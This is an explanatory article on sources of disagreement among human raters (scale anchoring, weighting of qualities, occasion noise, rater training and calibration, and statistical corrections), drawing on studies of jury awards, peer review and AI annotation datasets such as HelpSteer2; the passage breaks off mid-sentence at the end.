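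Labels for text also depend on how the task is laid out. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes, as background, an experiment in which annotators marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. With both questions on one screen, they found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. Splitting the questions over two screens or changing their order changed the results significantly.

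### Points without a shared meaning

Even if Ana remembers exactly what she means by a 5, she may disagree with Ben because he means something else by it. An experiment on jury awards shows how much this difference can matter.

American juries can make a company pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish it, not to compensate the victim. For *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave them short descriptions of ten cases in which a customer had sued a firm over an injury. Every case had one version with a medium-sized firm and one with a large firm. Four cases also had versions with more and less serious injuries, which made 28 versions. Each person judged one version of each case, and saw the first case on its own before receiving the other nine. They were told to assume that the victim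 had already won $200,000 in compensation.

Some participants rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Others rated how severely it should be punished, also from 0 to 6, and the rest chose an amount of punitive damages in dollars. To simulate a jury, the researchers drew 12 people's answers at random for each of the 28 versions and took the median as the verdict. They repeated this to get 60 sets of 28 verdicts for each type of answer, and correlated the sets with one another. They also tried juries of 30.

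| What the simulated juries decided | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Juries that used the bounded scales largely agreed on which cases were worse, but juries that set dollar amounts often disagreed. In the case that people most wanted to punish, 95% of simulated awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. Punishment verdicts even predicted the whole sample's dollar awards better than dollar verdicts did. They had a correlation of 0.77 with the median award of everyone who had set an amount for that case, compared with 0.69 for dollar verdicts.

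The researchers attribute the erratic awards to "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a standard item with a fixed number, such as a tone that everyone must call 5. Without one, people choose their own starting number and rate other items in proportion to it. One person might give two noises 200 and 500, while another gives them 10 and 25. Both rate the second noise two and a half times as loud as the first, but one person's numbers are 20 times the other's. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman quote a participant in a loudness experiment who enjoyed having no standard because "I could just relax and contemplate the tones".

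Dollar awards have a true zero but no upper limit, and few people know what a $2 million fine would mean to a company. The 0-to-6 scales had an upper limit and a description of each end. Sunstein (2024) writes in *The outrage heuristic* that people agree substantially more about brightness or loudness once they have a modulus (a reference example with an assigned number), and that an upper limit and descriptions of some of the points also bring their answers closer together.

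The contrast in the jury experiment is partly due to the correlation formula, because a few enormous awards can dominate the result. Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms of awards are fairly predictable. Taking logarithms turns a constant factor, such as 20, into a constant difference, like the half point Ana habitually deducts. However, the researchers point out that defendants have to pay the award itself, in dollars.

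Juries of 12 also even out many differences between individuals. If $r$ is the correlation between single raters, the correlation between averages of 12 is

$$r_{12} = \frac{12r}{1 + 11r}$$

A value of 0.89 for juries corresponds to only about 0.40 for individuals, an approximation because the simulated juries used medians. So the bounded scales were consistent enough for a panel, but one person's score was still a poor guide to another's.

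The simulated juries did not discuss their cases. When Schkade and colleagues later had 3,048 people deliberate in 509 mock juries, dollar awards became even less predictable. Discussion tended to make high awards higher and low awards lower. Exxon paid for both studies, though the researchers say it had no responsibility for the analysis or conclusions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the upper limit from that of the descriptions. Firm size also affected the dollar amounts, since people fined large firms about twice as much as medium-sized ones without wanting to punish them more severely. Still, people gave far more consistent numbers when they knew where the scale ended and what its ends meant. The main problem was the undefined unit, and a typical quality scale has a milder version of it. If a form describes only 1 and 7, raters have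 to decide for themselves what a 4 means, unless they get descriptions or examples of the points in between.

Categories with vague names have the same problem. Eye specialists who agreed on which retinas looked worse still disagreed about where "plus disease" began. Similarly, "acceptable" is no better defined than a 4 unless someone has specified what makes an answer acceptable.

### Habits of using the scale

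Some people give lower scores than others. In the punitive damages experiment, women rated the firms' behaviour 0.52 points more outrageous than men did, on average, and wanted 0.37 points more punishment. But women's and men's average punishment ratings had a correlation of 0.97 across the cases, so the two groups ranked the cases almost identically.

Raters also tend to avoid the ends of a scale when they have little to compare an item with. Someone who has read only one chatbot answer has good reason to save the 1 and the 7 on a seven-point scale for later answers that may be worse or better. People who saw a case on its own rated it nearer the middle of the scale. After seeing other cases, they rated the serious ones as more serious and the mild ones as milder. The spread of a rater's scores can therefore change during a single session.

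*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared how people and AI models scored the same summaries from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of scores at each point on the scale for coherence, meaning how well the parts of a summary fit together.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 14% | 36% | 20% | 25% |
| Gemini-Flash | 4% | 39% | 52% | 5% | 0% |
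| Mistral-v3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 57% | 42% |

A 4 from Gemini-Flash put a summary in the model's top 5%, while a 4 from Mistral-v3 put it in the bottom 58%. Mistral-v3 was in effect using a two-point scale, so each score could carry at most about 1 bit of information, however well the model judged the summaries. Scores spread like the human raters' could carry up to about 2.1 bits. People can use a scale this narrowly too, and when they rated fluency, 88% of their scores were 5s, which left little room to separate good summaries from excellent ones.

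On long scales, people favour round numbers, as Roitero and colleagues' crowd workers did on the slider. Rounding to the nearest ten can exaggerate a small difference, by turning 74 and 76 into 70 and 80, or hide a larger one, by turning both 66 and 74 into 70. But it has little effect on the order of the items. If Ana and Ben both rounded every score this way on the 100-point scale from the previous section, their correlation would fall only from 0.80 to 0.77.

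Raters answering a yes/no question can't avoid the extremes of a scale or favour round numbers, but they can still be lenient. With three or more ordered classes, they can again avoid the extremes by choosing a middle one.

### One number for several qualities

An overall score has to combine everything the rater cares about. Two raters who agree about an answer's accuracy and style will still give it different overall scores if they weight these qualities differently.

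Suppose accuracy makes up 80% of Ana's overall score and style 20%. Ben gives accuracy 40% and style 60%. One answer is accurate but clumsy, and another is well written but contains mistakes. Ana and Ben agree exactly on how accurate and how well written each answer is:

| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Ana's overall score | Ben's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but clumsy | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
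| Well written but wrong | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

Ana's score for the first answer is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, and Ben's is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. They prefer different answers, so asking them to compare the two would not remove the disagreement. Asking whether each answer is acceptable would not remove it either, because with a cut-off of 4.5, Ana would accept only the first answer and Ben only the second. They would give the same labels if asked about accuracy and style separately.

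The gap between their scores for any answer is

$$\text{Ana} - \text{Ben} = 0.4 \times (\text{accuracy} - \text{style})$$

Ana and Ben agree perfectly about an answer whose accuracy and style are equally good, and disagree most about an answer that is good in one and bad in the other. So the effect of their different weights depends on which answers they rate. If accuracy and style vary equally and are unrelated, Ana's and Ben's overall scores have a correlation of 0.74, even though neither makes any errors. If accuracy and style correlate at 0.5, the correlation between Ana's and Ben's scores rises to 0.90. A model that writes fluently whether or not it is right would produce more of the answers they disagree about.

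Researchers can estimate a rater's weights from their scores using judgement analysis, a method described in the Brunswik Society's newsletter (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021). They fit an equation that predicts one rater's scores from the features of each case. The share of variance that the equation explains, $R^2$, measures how consistently the rater uses those features, and the remainder, 1 − $R^2$, counts as inconsistency. If accuracy and style explained 80% of the variance in Ana's scores, the other 20% would count as inconsistency.

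But some of that 20% might reflect a stable view about something the equation leaves out. Ana's experience in a pharmacy makes her stricter about medical mistakes, and this would show up as noise in an equation with only accuracy and style.

People can also convey more when they judge several qualities separately. Pollack and Ficks varied tones in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, and asked listeners to rate each feature. Listeners conveyed 7.2 bits in total, enough to distinguish about 150 kinds of tone. They conveyed only 1.2 bits per feature, roughly half of what listeners manage when pitch or loudness varies alone, but the total is far more than one rating could convey.

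### The same rater on another day

To measure occasion noise, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Each task had only two or three possible labels.

| Question | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
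|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is this text positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one statement follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People changed about a quarter of their own labels, matching their earlier answers 74.2% of the time. Two different people matched 66.7% of the time. If raters had no lasting differences of opinion and varied only from one occasion to another, two people would match as often as one person matches themselves. So about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement between people would remain even without lasting differences. Agreement was probably lower than it would be for ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Some workers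 may also have been inattentive.

Abercrombie and colleagues had the reasonable idea of using repeated labels to tell different kinds of disagreement apart, but it failed its first test. They reasoned that an item may be a matter of opinion if raters stick to their own answers but disagree with one another, and may be ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. Two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their categories did not predict how consistent the raters had been. The researchers also often disagreed about the categories, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

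Scores do not look clearly less consistent than labels on this kind of test. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases (67%) for overall similarity, 18 (75%) for form and 19 (79%) for meaning. The sample is tiny and the items were not chosen for being difficult, so the comparison with Abercrombie and colleagues' labels is rough. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's trial, crowd workers gave the same rating again 63% of the time.

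Preferences also change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They chose it again in 73.9% of cases when they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". We would expect this if occasion noise matters most when two answers are nearly equal. The researchers kept only the "much better" judgements for testing their models, which made the data more consistent but removed the close cases.

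Researchers seldom collect the repeated judgements needed to measure how consistent annotators are with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported this. More than half of these were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out how long annotators had waited before judging an item again, and most of the rest repeated items within the same session. Annotators may remember their first answers after such a short gap, so the reported figures probably overstate how consistent people are.

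## How much do guidelines and rater training help?

Guidelines and training help most when raters have misunderstood a scale. They do less to change how harshly or leniently a rater habitually scores, and they can end a difference of opinion only if the people who design them pick a side.

### What guidelines and training change

Ana gave answer A, the one with the mistake about ibuprofen and blood pressure, a 5, and Ben gave it a 3. Part of the gap was occasion noise. If they scored the answer on many different days, Ana would average 4.4 and Ben 3.5.

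Definitions and anchors reduce differences in offset and spread, because raters no longer have to invent a meaning for each point. Suppose both raters learn to use the scale exactly as the whole panel does. Ben's average rises to 4.8, while Ana's stays at 4.4 because her severity and wide spread happen to cancel out on this answer. Ana now gives the lower score, which fits her lower opinion of the answer. The remaining 0.4-point gap comes from their different views of the mistake about blood pressure. If they also shared the panel's view of that mistake, both would average 5.0.

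Raters disagree less when guidelines specify how much each criterion counts. Ana based 80% of her overall score on accuracy, and Ben 40%. If guidelines set the share at 70%, both will give 4.8 to the accurate but clumsy answer from the previous section and 4.2 to the well-written but wrong one. With any share below 62.5%, the second answer gets the higher score. Ana and Ben would agree perfectly whichever share the guidelines set, so we can't tell from their agreement whether 70% was a good choice.

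Worked examples with feedback can teach raters both what a score means and how much a mistake matters, for instance by showing that an answer with a certain mistake should get a 4. None of these measures removes occasion noise, though precise definitions probably reduce it by leaving raters less to decide afresh each day.

### Rewriting a vague scale

Suppose a form asks how helpful an answer is, from 1 ("not helpful") to 5 ("very helpful"), and describes none of the points in between. A developer could replace it with this:

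| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Answers the question fully and without errors |
| 4 | Answers the question, and any errors or gaps would not change what the user does |
| 3 | Answers the question, but an error or gap could lead some users to a worse decision |
| 2 | Gives relevant information without answering the question |
| 1 | Is off the subject, or would probably lead to harm |

On the vague scale, Ana might give answer A a 3 and Ben a 2 because Ben is stricter. On the new scale, they both have to ask whether the mistake could change what the user does. Ben thinks it couldn't, because the answer recommends only a few days' use, so he gives it a 4. Ana gives it a 3 because someone who believes ibuprofen can't affect blood pressure might keep taking it for weeks.

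They are still one point apart, but now they disagree about something a pharmacist could help settle. The developer can then add answer A to the guidelines as a worked example, with its score and the reason for it.

The new descriptions also limit Answer B, which only advises the user to ask a doctor, to a score of 2 at best, however wise a rater thinks that advice is. Raters might not notice this decision.

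### Learning what the points mean

Even experienced raters may not know what the points on a familiar scale stand for. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch or not watch an 11-minute training video. It explained the nine-point scale that the US National Institutes of Health uses for grant proposals, on which 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor. The professors then scored four short descriptions. One described a strong proposal with numerous minor weaknesses, which should get a 4.

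Raters who had seen the training video chose the right score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Professors who had served on an average of 19 review panels did no better than novices. Without training, both professors and novices scored the weaker proposals too generously. Sattler and colleagues suspected that such errors come from habits formed in marking students' work, since half marks are a fail at a university but the middle of this scale means "good".

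Participants in this trial scored descriptions copied word for word from the official scoring guide, not actual proposals. The researchers call their result a best case and cite earlier studies in which the ICC for full proposals was only 0.2 to 0.4. The estimates are also imprecise because participants scored only four descriptions (the 95% confidence intervals, 0.71 to 0.99 and 0.32 to 0.96, overlap). The trial shows that a short explanation can correct misunderstandings of a scale, but not how much disagreement about real proposals would remain.

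Written descriptions are not always enough. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, researchers tested written benchmarks with handlers of search dogs and concluded that a list alone did not help at least some raters. They thought these raters might need to discuss the levels and see examples. According to Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, researchers who study how managers rate employees also now concentrate on training, because they no longer expect better-worded scales to make ratings more accurate.

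Scored examples can teach raters to use a scale well. Davis (2014), in *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, asked 20 experienced English teachers to score recordings from the TOEFL speaking test. At first, their only guidance was a set of recordings with official scores. Their severity and consistency already met the usual standard for a language test in actual use. Training with written criteria, explained examples and feedback then brought their scores closer to one another and to the official ones. The more accurate raters went back to the examples more often and took longer to decide. All the raters were experienced teachers, so the examples alone might not have been enough for beginners.

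### Practice with feedback

Frame-of-reference training combines these methods. A trainer explains each quality the raters will judge and describes good and poor performance. The raters then score a practice case, and the trainer compares their scores with experts' scores and explains the differences.

Two reviews have combined the trials of this training in performance appraisal. They measure accuracy by closeness to experts' scores and report the training's effect as *d*, the difference in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters, in standard deviations. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, *d* was 0.83 in Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review and 0.50 in *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. The later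 review included more than four times as many studies, so 0.50 is the better estimate.

Roch and colleagues also found that training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the two largest gains was in Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with the experts' scores across several employees, for one quality at a time. Differences in offset and spread don't affect a correlation, so frame-of-reference training probably changes which employees raters consider better, as well as correcting how they use the scale.

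It is less clear which part of the training produces the gain. *Rater training*, a study in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, used a more demanding control group than earlier trials. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback increased that effect. Teaching raters the standards made them agree more with one another, but their ratings were no more accurate than the control group's.

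Warning raters about common errors works less well. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) divided 108 people into four groups and had them rate videotaped performances. Error training, which covers faults such as leniency, reduced the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores for separate qualities. It did not reduce leniency or make ratings more accurate. Accuracy training reduced leniency and improved accuracy, but people who received both kinds of training were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone. One possible reason is that employees who are good at one thing are often good at others, so raters who vary their scores to avoid a halo effect may introduce new errors.

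### Training for labels

Raters also need training to assign labels consistently. Reviewers use the Cochrane risk of bias tool to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* compared pairs of inexperienced reviewers who had received either standardised or minimal training. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* measured agreement on similar labels before and after training, using AC₁, another chance-corrected coefficient.

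In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, raters scored how well junior doctors taught. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review, describes a trial in which eight surgeons scored a video of someone tying a knot. Some of the surgeons had first watched a video about rating errors.

| What people judged | Measure | Little or no training | After training |
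|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in clinical trials (labels) | Kappa | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Flaws in melanoma prediction studies (labels) | AC₁ | 0.07 to 0.54 | 0.29 to 0.78 |
| Doctors' teaching (scores) | ICC | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| A surgical knot (scores) | Cronbach's alpha | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Because the coefficients differ, we can't tell whether training helps scores or labels more, but untrained people can clearly be as inconsistent with labels as with numbers. In the melanoma study, agreement barely improved in two of the four areas that reviewers judged. The surgeons already agreed well, so they had little room to improve. With only eight surgeons, the apparent fall in their agreement could easily be due to chance.

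Studies that measure the same people before and after training may exaggerate its effect, because people also improve with practice. When Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested how accurately people observed events in a film, everyone did better each time, whatever training they had received.

### Severity that survives training

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) studied 16 people who scored essays for an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed these gaps and made most raters more consistent with themselves, but some remained significantly harsher than others.

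Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, cites other studies in which such differences survived training, and one in which they persisted for three years. He also quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who thought training should aim to make each examiner self-consistent. Test organisers could then correct for the remaining severity statistically, which is much easier when an examiner's severity doesn't change from day to day.

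Training can reduce differences in how severely raters score without removing them. In *Re-training writing raters online*, both online and face-to-face sessions narrowed these differences among examiners. How much a session achieves probably depends on how well raters already understand the scale. Sattler and colleagues corrected a large misunderstanding in 11 minutes, but experienced essay examiners seldom have one that large.

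Raters' standards can also drift after training. Testing organisations therefore use calibration sets, which are batches of essays with known scores that raters have to score accurately. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* describes them as a way to control drift during or between scoring periods. The drift may be small if the scoring is well organised. The scoring company Measurement Inc. reports in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* that mathematics marking was stable, while markers of short English answers gradually became slightly stricter. The estimated effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales of more than a hundred points.

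After training, Davis's teachers scored three more batches over about three weeks. Their scores kept moving slightly closer to the official ones but otherwise changed little, so more experience did not have the same effect as training.

### Calibration for AI data

Teams that collect data for AI models use similar methods. King, Burleigh and Smith (2026), in *Managing Subjectivity in Data Annotation*, describe a project in which careers experts rated AI answers. Before such projects, their organisation runs two or three practice rounds. Annotators label a small sample, compare their labels with those of experienced coders and discuss the differences, which sometimes leads the team to rewrite the guidelines. If annotators' standards drift later, the team stops for a refresher session.

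Many of the careers experts rated answers harshly at first because they compared each one with what they would have written. Machine learning specialists persuaded them to judge each answer on its own merits. King and colleagues give no agreement figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Teams can easily overestimate what a calibration session has achieved. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators coded AI responses on 20 attributes, held a workshop to resolve their disagreements and then coded independently again. If a team measures its progress on items it has just discussed, some of the gain may come from remembering the agreed answers.

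Agreement can also rise without new guidelines. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators scored film reviews from 1 to 10, then revised their own scores or other people's in a second pass. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.82 to 0.89. But someone who has seen another person's score no longer gives an independent opinion, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

### NVIDIA's helpfulness scores

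NVIDIA has published agreement figures from several stages of a large project in which people rated AI responses. For its first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. They then scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Only one person scored each response, so NVIDIA couldn't measure agreement on the dataset itself.

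For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators, from a pool of about 1,000, rate each response. Early agreement was low, so the researchers clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear. Annotators also scored the two responses to each prompt one after the other, which encouraged them to give a much better response a much higher score.

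| Quadratic weighted kappa | First collection | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

In conference slides, Wang and colleagues attribute the first rise in agreement on helpfulness to making sure annotators interpreted the guidelines correctly. But their paper lists other changes made at the same stage. If the first three annotators' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response, and the team kept the three scores that agreed best. This happened to about a fifth of responses, judging by the average of 3.41 annotators per response. The company that supplied the annotators also removed the work of people who often disagreed with others. The final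 filtering dropped responses whose three remaining scores still differed by more than two points. Altogether, the dataset leaves out about half of all annotations.

Removing the items that annotators disagree on most can raise agreement this much on its own. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the items on which two annotators' scores differed by three or four points, a tenth of the total, and weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70, though no scores had changed. Clearer guidelines probably helped NVIDIA's annotators, but the published figures can't show by how much, and they don't show how well a new annotator with the same guidelines would agree with the old ones.

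Whether to discard outliers depends on why they differ from the other scores. The slides give the example of five scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Their average is 0.8, but averaging only the three that agree best gives 0. This filtered score is better if the person who wrote 4 was careless, but worse if that person was the only one to check the facts and find that the answer was right.

After these changes, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94, up from 0.85 in the first dataset, so the two scores were almost the same measurement. Wang and colleagues think correctness mattered more to helpfulness because nearly all the new responses were coherent. A halo effect could also have contributed, if annotators formed one impression of an answer and used it for both scores.

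### Rescaling scores from written explanations

Raters' explanations sometimes show that they noticed the same fault and scored it differently. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, tried to correct such differences after the scores were collected. Eight crowd workers judged AI answers to questions about news articles, with five workers judging each answer. They labelled each answer "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", and explained why. In one case, several workers noticed that an answer left out the possibility that sherpas would not return to work, but some called this a minor omission and others a major one.

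The researchers gave GPT-4 each worker's label and explanation, with a rubric for turning them into a score from 0 to 100. A complete answer got 100. Answers lost 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major point. Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgements, and the researchers measured how far other methods' scores were from the experts' average.

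| How the researchers produced the scores | Average distance from the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| Fixed values of 100, 70, 30 and 0 for the four labels | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 with explanations but no rubric | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with explanations and the rubric | 8.1 |
| The average GPT-4 score, with the rubric, for each label | 8.4 |

Without the rubric, GPT-4 did worse than the fixed values. The explanations helped much less than the rubric did, since giving every "missing minor" judgement a score of about 79 and every "missing major" about 51 was almost as accurate as reading each explanation. So most of the gain over the fixed values came from spacing the four labels better. The explanations did help GPT-4 order the "missing minor" judgements roughly as the experts did.

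The method also did not make the workers agree more. The average rank correlation between two workers was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. The rubric may be part of the reason. It gives at least 70 points to a worker who called the omission about the sherpas minor, and at most 60 to one who called it major. Rescaling can shrink the gap between their scores from 40 points to 10, but it can't make the scores equal or reverse their order. Wadhwa and colleagues did not regard this as a failure, because they did not want to remove real differences of opinion.

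More recent work gives guidelines to AI annotators. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) takes instructions written for people and revises them in repeated rounds of labelling, checking and rewriting, as a team would when training new staff. This should suit tasks with known correct labels. But unlike rescaling, using an AI annotator replaces human opinions about each item.

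### Agreement on the wrong thing

Training can teach raters to make the same mistake. Suppose the true quality of answers has a variance of 1, and each rater adds independent errors with a variance of 1. Two raters' scores then correlate at 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50, and each rater's scores correlate at 0.71 with true quality.

Training now halves the errors, but it also teaches everyone to reward long answers. Let this habit add a variance of 1, unrelated to quality. The correlation between raters rises to

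$$\frac{1 + 1}{1 + 1 + 0.5} = 0.80$$

while a rater's correlation with true quality falls to 1 / √2.5, or 0.63. A larger panel makes the comparison worse. Averaging many untrained raters removes almost all of their errors, so the correlation with quality approaches 1. The trained raters all share the habit of rewarding length, so their average can never do better than 0.71.

Some evidence suggests a similar but less dramatic gap between agreement and accuracy. In *Rater training*, teaching raters the standards increased agreement but not accuracy. In *Teaching raters to see*, a small 2026 pilot in the training of health professionals, the ICC was 0.81 between trained raters but 0.62 between the raters and an expert standard. The confidence intervals were wide, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

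Experts' scores can be wrong too. In King and colleagues' study, machine learning specialists persuaded careers experts to be less harsh. This may have corrected an unreasonable standard, but it may also have taught the experts to overlook faults that only they could see. To find out, someone would have to compare the scores with an outcome, such as whether people who followed the advice made better choices.

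### Applying a rule or collecting opinions

Guidelines can also hide real differences of opinion. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished two ways to collect judgements about subjective matters such as hate speech. In prescriptive annotation, people apply one written standard and disagreement counts as error, while in descriptive annotation they give their own views and disagreement is part of the result.

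Dsouza and Kovatchev took the descriptive approach by leaving "quality" undefined. Their weighted kappa of 0.48 would be poor for raters applying a rule, but for raters giving their own opinions it might simply reflect how much those opinions agree.

Suppose ten people score answer B, "ask a doctor", on the vague five-point scale. Six find it useless and give it a 2. Four think it is the only responsible advice and give it a 4. With the new descriptions, all ten give it a 2. Agreement is perfect, but nobody can tell from the scores that four of them disagree with the rule. If those four are mostly older people or people with chronic illnesses, a model trained on the scores will serve them worse, and the high agreement will make the problem harder to notice.

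The main argument for a written rule is that a training signal has to reward something in particular. Without a rule, the average score for answer B is 2.8, which matches no rater's opinion and would change if the developer hired different people. If only one person scores each answer, the model gets a 2 or a 4 depending on the rater, so vague guidelines don't preserve both opinions. The developer still ends up with a target, but it isn't written down, so no one can read it or object to it.

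This argument is strongest for questions with a correct answer and for rules that a developer has a right to set. Whether ibuprofen affects blood pressure is a factual question, so a rater who gets it wrong needs training. A company may also decide that its chatbot must never suggest a dose, and raters who dislike the rule should still apply it.

The case for descriptive annotation is stronger when a developer wants to know what people prefer, or when users differ and the model could adapt to them. In these cases, a rule would replace the information the developer wants. To keep that information, the developer has to store each person's answer, not just the average.

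Many projects need both kinds of question. Raters could mark factual errors under strict guidelines and separately say, by their own standards, how useful they found the answer. Wang and colleagues instead allowed some disagreement within a single scale. They kept responses whose helpfulness scores differed by up to two points, because such differences can reflect personal preferences as well as misunderstandings.

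## Can inconsistent scores be corrected afterwards?

Some raters remain harsher than others even after training, so people who use their scores often try to correct the numbers. Any correction assumes something about how raters go wrong, and it can make the scores worse if that assumption is false.

### Averaging several raters

The simplest correction is to have several people score each item and take the average. This assumes that their errors are independent, so that one person's generosity tends to offset another's harshness. Suppose the true quality of some answers has a variance of 2 and each rater's errors have a variance of 3. A single score has a reliability of 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.40. Averaging six raters leaves the true variance at 2 but divides the error variance by six, to 0.5, so reliability rises to 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. The calculation for juries of 12 was one case of the Spearman–Brown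 formula, which for $k$ raters is:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of one rater. Each added rater raises reliability by less than the one before. A second rater raises it from 0.40 to 0.57, but going from 0.80 to 0.90 takes eight more raters.

If the same six people score every answer, their offsets don't affect the ranking because every average contains the same six offsets. If different people score different answers, the offsets count as errors and lower $\rho$.

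Averaging can't remove an error that all the raters share, such as the trained raters' habit of rewarding long answers. The formula doesn't reveal such errors either, because it treats whatever raters agree on as real.

An experiment in peer review suggests that the formula can overestimate the reliability of average scores. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, divided the variance of the conference's roughly 6,000 scores into three parts: 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for reviewers' offsets and 1.27 for opinions particular to one reviewer. With the offsets removed, a single score would have a reliability of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Each paper had at least three reviewers per committee, so the formula predicts a correlation of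 about 0.75 between the two committees' average scores. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065.

Cortes and Lawrence considered 0.55 consistent with their model, but they compared it with 0.50, the figure for single reviewers. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee discuss papers. If discussion makes their scores more similar, those scores share errors that the other committee's scores don't.

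### Standardising each rater's scores

Standardising is meant to remove differences in offset and spread. It subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{rater's mean}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

(Some reinforcement learning methods apply the same formula to the rewards for a group of responses.) *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of translation ratings, describes the formula's usual purpose, which is to stop harsh raters from dominating a ranking when there is no reason to trust them more than the others.

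Suppose Clara scores three answers 5, 6 and 7, while Dev scores three different answers 1, 3 and 5. Standardising turns both sets into −1, 0 and +1. Dev's 5 now ranks above Clara's 5. This is right if Clara is lenient, Dev is severe and both received equally good answers. But perhaps both raters score exactly as a large panel would, and Dev simply received worse answers:

| | Clara's three answers | Dev's three answers |
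|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Standardised scores | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Panel's scores if the raters differ | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Panel's scores if the answers differ | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 3, 5 |

In the second case, Dev's best answer is only as good as Clara's worst and two points worse than her best, but standardising ranks it above her worst and level with her best. No calculation on these six scores can show which explanation is right.

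Assigning answers at random solves this problem only if each rater scores enough of them. With a few answers each, some raters will get a better batch by luck, and subtracting their averages penalises those answers. If raters differ only in offset, subtracting averages improves the ranking only when each person scores more than

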